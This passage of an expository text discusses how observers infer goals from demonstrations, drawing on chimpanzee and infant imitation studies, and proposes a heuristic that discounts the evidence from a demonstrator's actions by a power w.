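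Tennie and colleagues therefore designed a test in which some chimpanzees saw an agent achieve a result but could not copy the method. A peanut lay out of reach at the bottom of an upright tube. A chimpanzee could get it by spitting water into the tube until the peanut floated to the top, but in an earlier study only seven of 44 had worked this out. The researchers took chimpanzees that had not solved the problem and showed them either another chimpanzee spitting water into the tube or a person pouring it from a bottle. The second group had no bottle, so they had to think of spitting on their own.

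Both demonstrations made success more likely, and the researchers found no difference between them, though with about 14 chimpanzees in each group they could easily have missed a modest difference. Like the walker at the wall, the chimpanzees that watched the bottle had to reach a demonstrated result by a method nobody had shown them, and some did. It helped that they already knew how to spit and that the result suggested what to do, since seeing the water raise the peanut shows that the tube needs water.

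Huang, in *Outcome-Based Observational Learning in Human Infants*, tested how much 17-month-olds learn from an end state. A curtain hid the adult's action from some of the infants. Two tasks involved combining separate pieces, such as hanging a loop on a prong. On these tasks, infants who saw the object before and after the action, along with the position of the adult's hands, did as well as infants who saw the whole action. Infants who saw only the end state did less well, but better than those who saw no demonstration. On two other tasks, which involved moving part of a single object, only the full demonstration helped.

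A second experiment showed infants the object before and after the action but hid the adult's hands. These infants did no better than those given only the end state. Seeing the hands may have helped infants tell which part of the scene the adult had changed on purpose. But for two of the four objects, the end state in the first experiment was just a beep from behind the curtain. One of these objects required the infant to press a button with a stick. On that task, 19 of 20 infants succeeded after seeing the hands and the object, compared with eight of 20 who had only heard the beep. Some of this gap must come from not seeing where the stick went.

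### Failed attempts and odd methods

An observer can also infer the wrong goal from a result. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to complete a task with each of five toys. For example, the adult tried to pull a dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end. He also tried to hang a loop on a prong, but dropped it too far left, then too far right, then too low. Of three other groups, one saw him succeed, one saw him handle the toys without attempting anything, and one saw no demonstration. Each group had 10 children.

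| What the children saw | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
| --- | --- |
| Failed attempts | 40 of 50 |
| Successful demonstrations | 38 of 50 |
| Handling without an attempt | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

An observer who went by results alone would have misread the adult's goals. The dumbbell was in one piece after every attempt, so he would have seemed to want it intact, and the loop ended up in three different places, so he would have seemed to have no goal for it. The children who saw these failures did as well as those who saw successes, so they must have learned something from the actions.

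In a second experiment, a machine with pincers made the same movements, including slipping off the dumbbell. Only 10 per cent of children then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60 per cent of those who had watched a person, although both groups watched closely. Meltzoff concludes that children of this age understand people, but not machines, as having goals. But in a later study that Huang describes, infants completed these acts as often after seeing the toys' starting and end states as after seeing failed attempts, so the attempts may have worked partly by showing what the toys could do.

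The adult's failures were easy to interpret because anyone who has pulled at a toy knows what pulling is meant to do. When an opaque plan fails, an observer has much less evidence of the goal. For example, a spectator who does not know the rules of chess and sees Kasparov lose could not tell from his moves what he was trying to do.

In another experiment, from 2002, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own heads. When she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21 per cent did. Carpenter and Call's explanation is that infants who saw her hands were free thought she probably had a good reason to use her head, while those who saw her hands were busy thought she had no better option, though they themselves could use their hands.

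This is a sensible rule for any observer, but the infants may not have been following it. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organization, researchers who repeated the experiment concluded that a distraction had probably caused the difference. Infants who were looking at the blanket might have paid less attention to the head. The two groups were also small, with 13 and 14 infants. Carpenter and Call cite a similar result with 12-month-olds on a different task, so the idea does not depend entirely on the lamp experiment.

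To apply the rule, an observer has to know what constrained the demonstrator. If a driver takes a back street because the main road is closed for the day, a learner should take the main road tomorrow. If the back street is always faster, the learner should copy the detour. A passenger who doesn't know about the closure can't tell whether to copy the route.

### Choosing what to copy

When mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, a learner can aim for the result and experiment with the steps. A child who ignores the top hole and gets no sticker can go back and try it. But suppose an apprentice surgeon who has never heard of germs sees the surgeon scrub before every operation. If the apprentice skipped the scrubbing, the operation would look just as successful at first, and the infection would appear days later. Copying the routine protects the patient even though the apprentice doesn't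 understand it.

Copying actions only works if the learner can perform them and the situation is similar enough. A walker can't use a climber's path, and the same problem arises when a machine imitates the states of a different body. Copying part of a plan can be worse than copying none of it. A weak chess player who copies a sacrifice but can't find the moves that justify it loses a piece for nothing, whereas poking the top hole does little harm whatever happens next.

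It also helps to see the demonstrator do the task in different ways. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues showed preschool children an adult performing three-action sequences on a toy, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. Some sequences were followed by music. In one condition, the same sequence, ABC, worked every time. In another, ABC, DBC and EBC worked, while ADC and AEC did not, which suggests that only B followed by C matters. In a third, all five sequences worked, which suggests that C alone is enough. The adult said she did not know how the toy worked. Each condition had 27 children, and the table shows what they did first when they got the toy.

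| Evidence | Adult | A full working sequence | Only B and C | Only C | Something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC always works | Does not know the toy | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B then C works | Does not know the toy | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Anything ending in C works | Does not know the toy | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| B then C works | Is teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second condition did only B and C, although they had never seen those two actions on their own. They had learned from the variety of sequences that they could leave out the first step. When another group saw the same sequences from an adult who said she was showing them how the toy worked, none of the children left out the first step. A teacher who knew that two actions were enough would presumably have shown just two.

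### Discounting the actions

Buchsbaum and colleagues explain the difference between the two adults with Bayes' rule:

P(causes | actions, effect) ∝ P(effect | actions, causes) × P(actions | causes) × P(causes).

The factor P(actions | causes) is the probability that the adult would choose these actions if those were the true causes of the music. If the adult does not know how the toy works, this factor is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. If the adult is a teacher, the factor should get full weight. The children were inferring what makes the toy play music rather than what the adult wanted, but an observer inferring a goal also has to decide how much weight to give the demonstrator's choice of actions. When the demonstrator is much stronger than the observer, neither ignoring that choice nor giving it full weight seems right, because the actions are not random but the observer's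 model of the reasons behind them is unreliable.

One compromise is to weaken the evidence from the actions without discarding it. In the earlier example of three unfamiliar moves, the actions favoured the wrong goal, B, by 216 to 1, and the outcome favoured the true goal, A, by 9.5 to 1. The observer can raise the odds from the actions to a power w between 0 and 1 and then combine the two:

odds in favour of A = 9.5 / 216ʷ.

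| Power w | Combined odds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore the actions) | 9.5 to 1 for A |
| 0.25 | 2.5 to 1 for A |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 for B |
| 1 (take the actions at face value) | 23 to 1 for B |

The observer favours the true goal, A, only if the power w is below log 9.5 / log 216, or about 0.42. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this threshold, because they multiply both sets of odds in the same way. They only make the observer more confident. After ten demonstrations, the odds are about 8,700 to 1 for A if w is 0.25, but about 79 to 1 for B if w is 0.5.

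This is a heuristic that does not follow from Bayes' rule. Unless w is 0, it counts the end state twice, once through the moves and once as the outcome. It also treats every move alike, although the observer may understand some of them. For example, a passenger who doesn't understand the route through the back streets can still recognize the final turn into the airport, and has no reason to discount it.

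The right value of w depends on how badly the observer's planner misjudges this demonstrator. The observer could measure this by checking how well the planner predicts the driver's turns on trips with known destinations. But if those trips mostly follow main roads, the planner will predict the turns well and the observer will set w close to 1, which is far too high for a trip through back streets that are not on the map.

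The observer also can't work out w from the conflict between the actions and the outcome. A demonstrator who makes strange moves that end in A may want A and know a better route, or may want B and have reached A by accident. Changing the situation, as in Marken's test, could separate these explanations.
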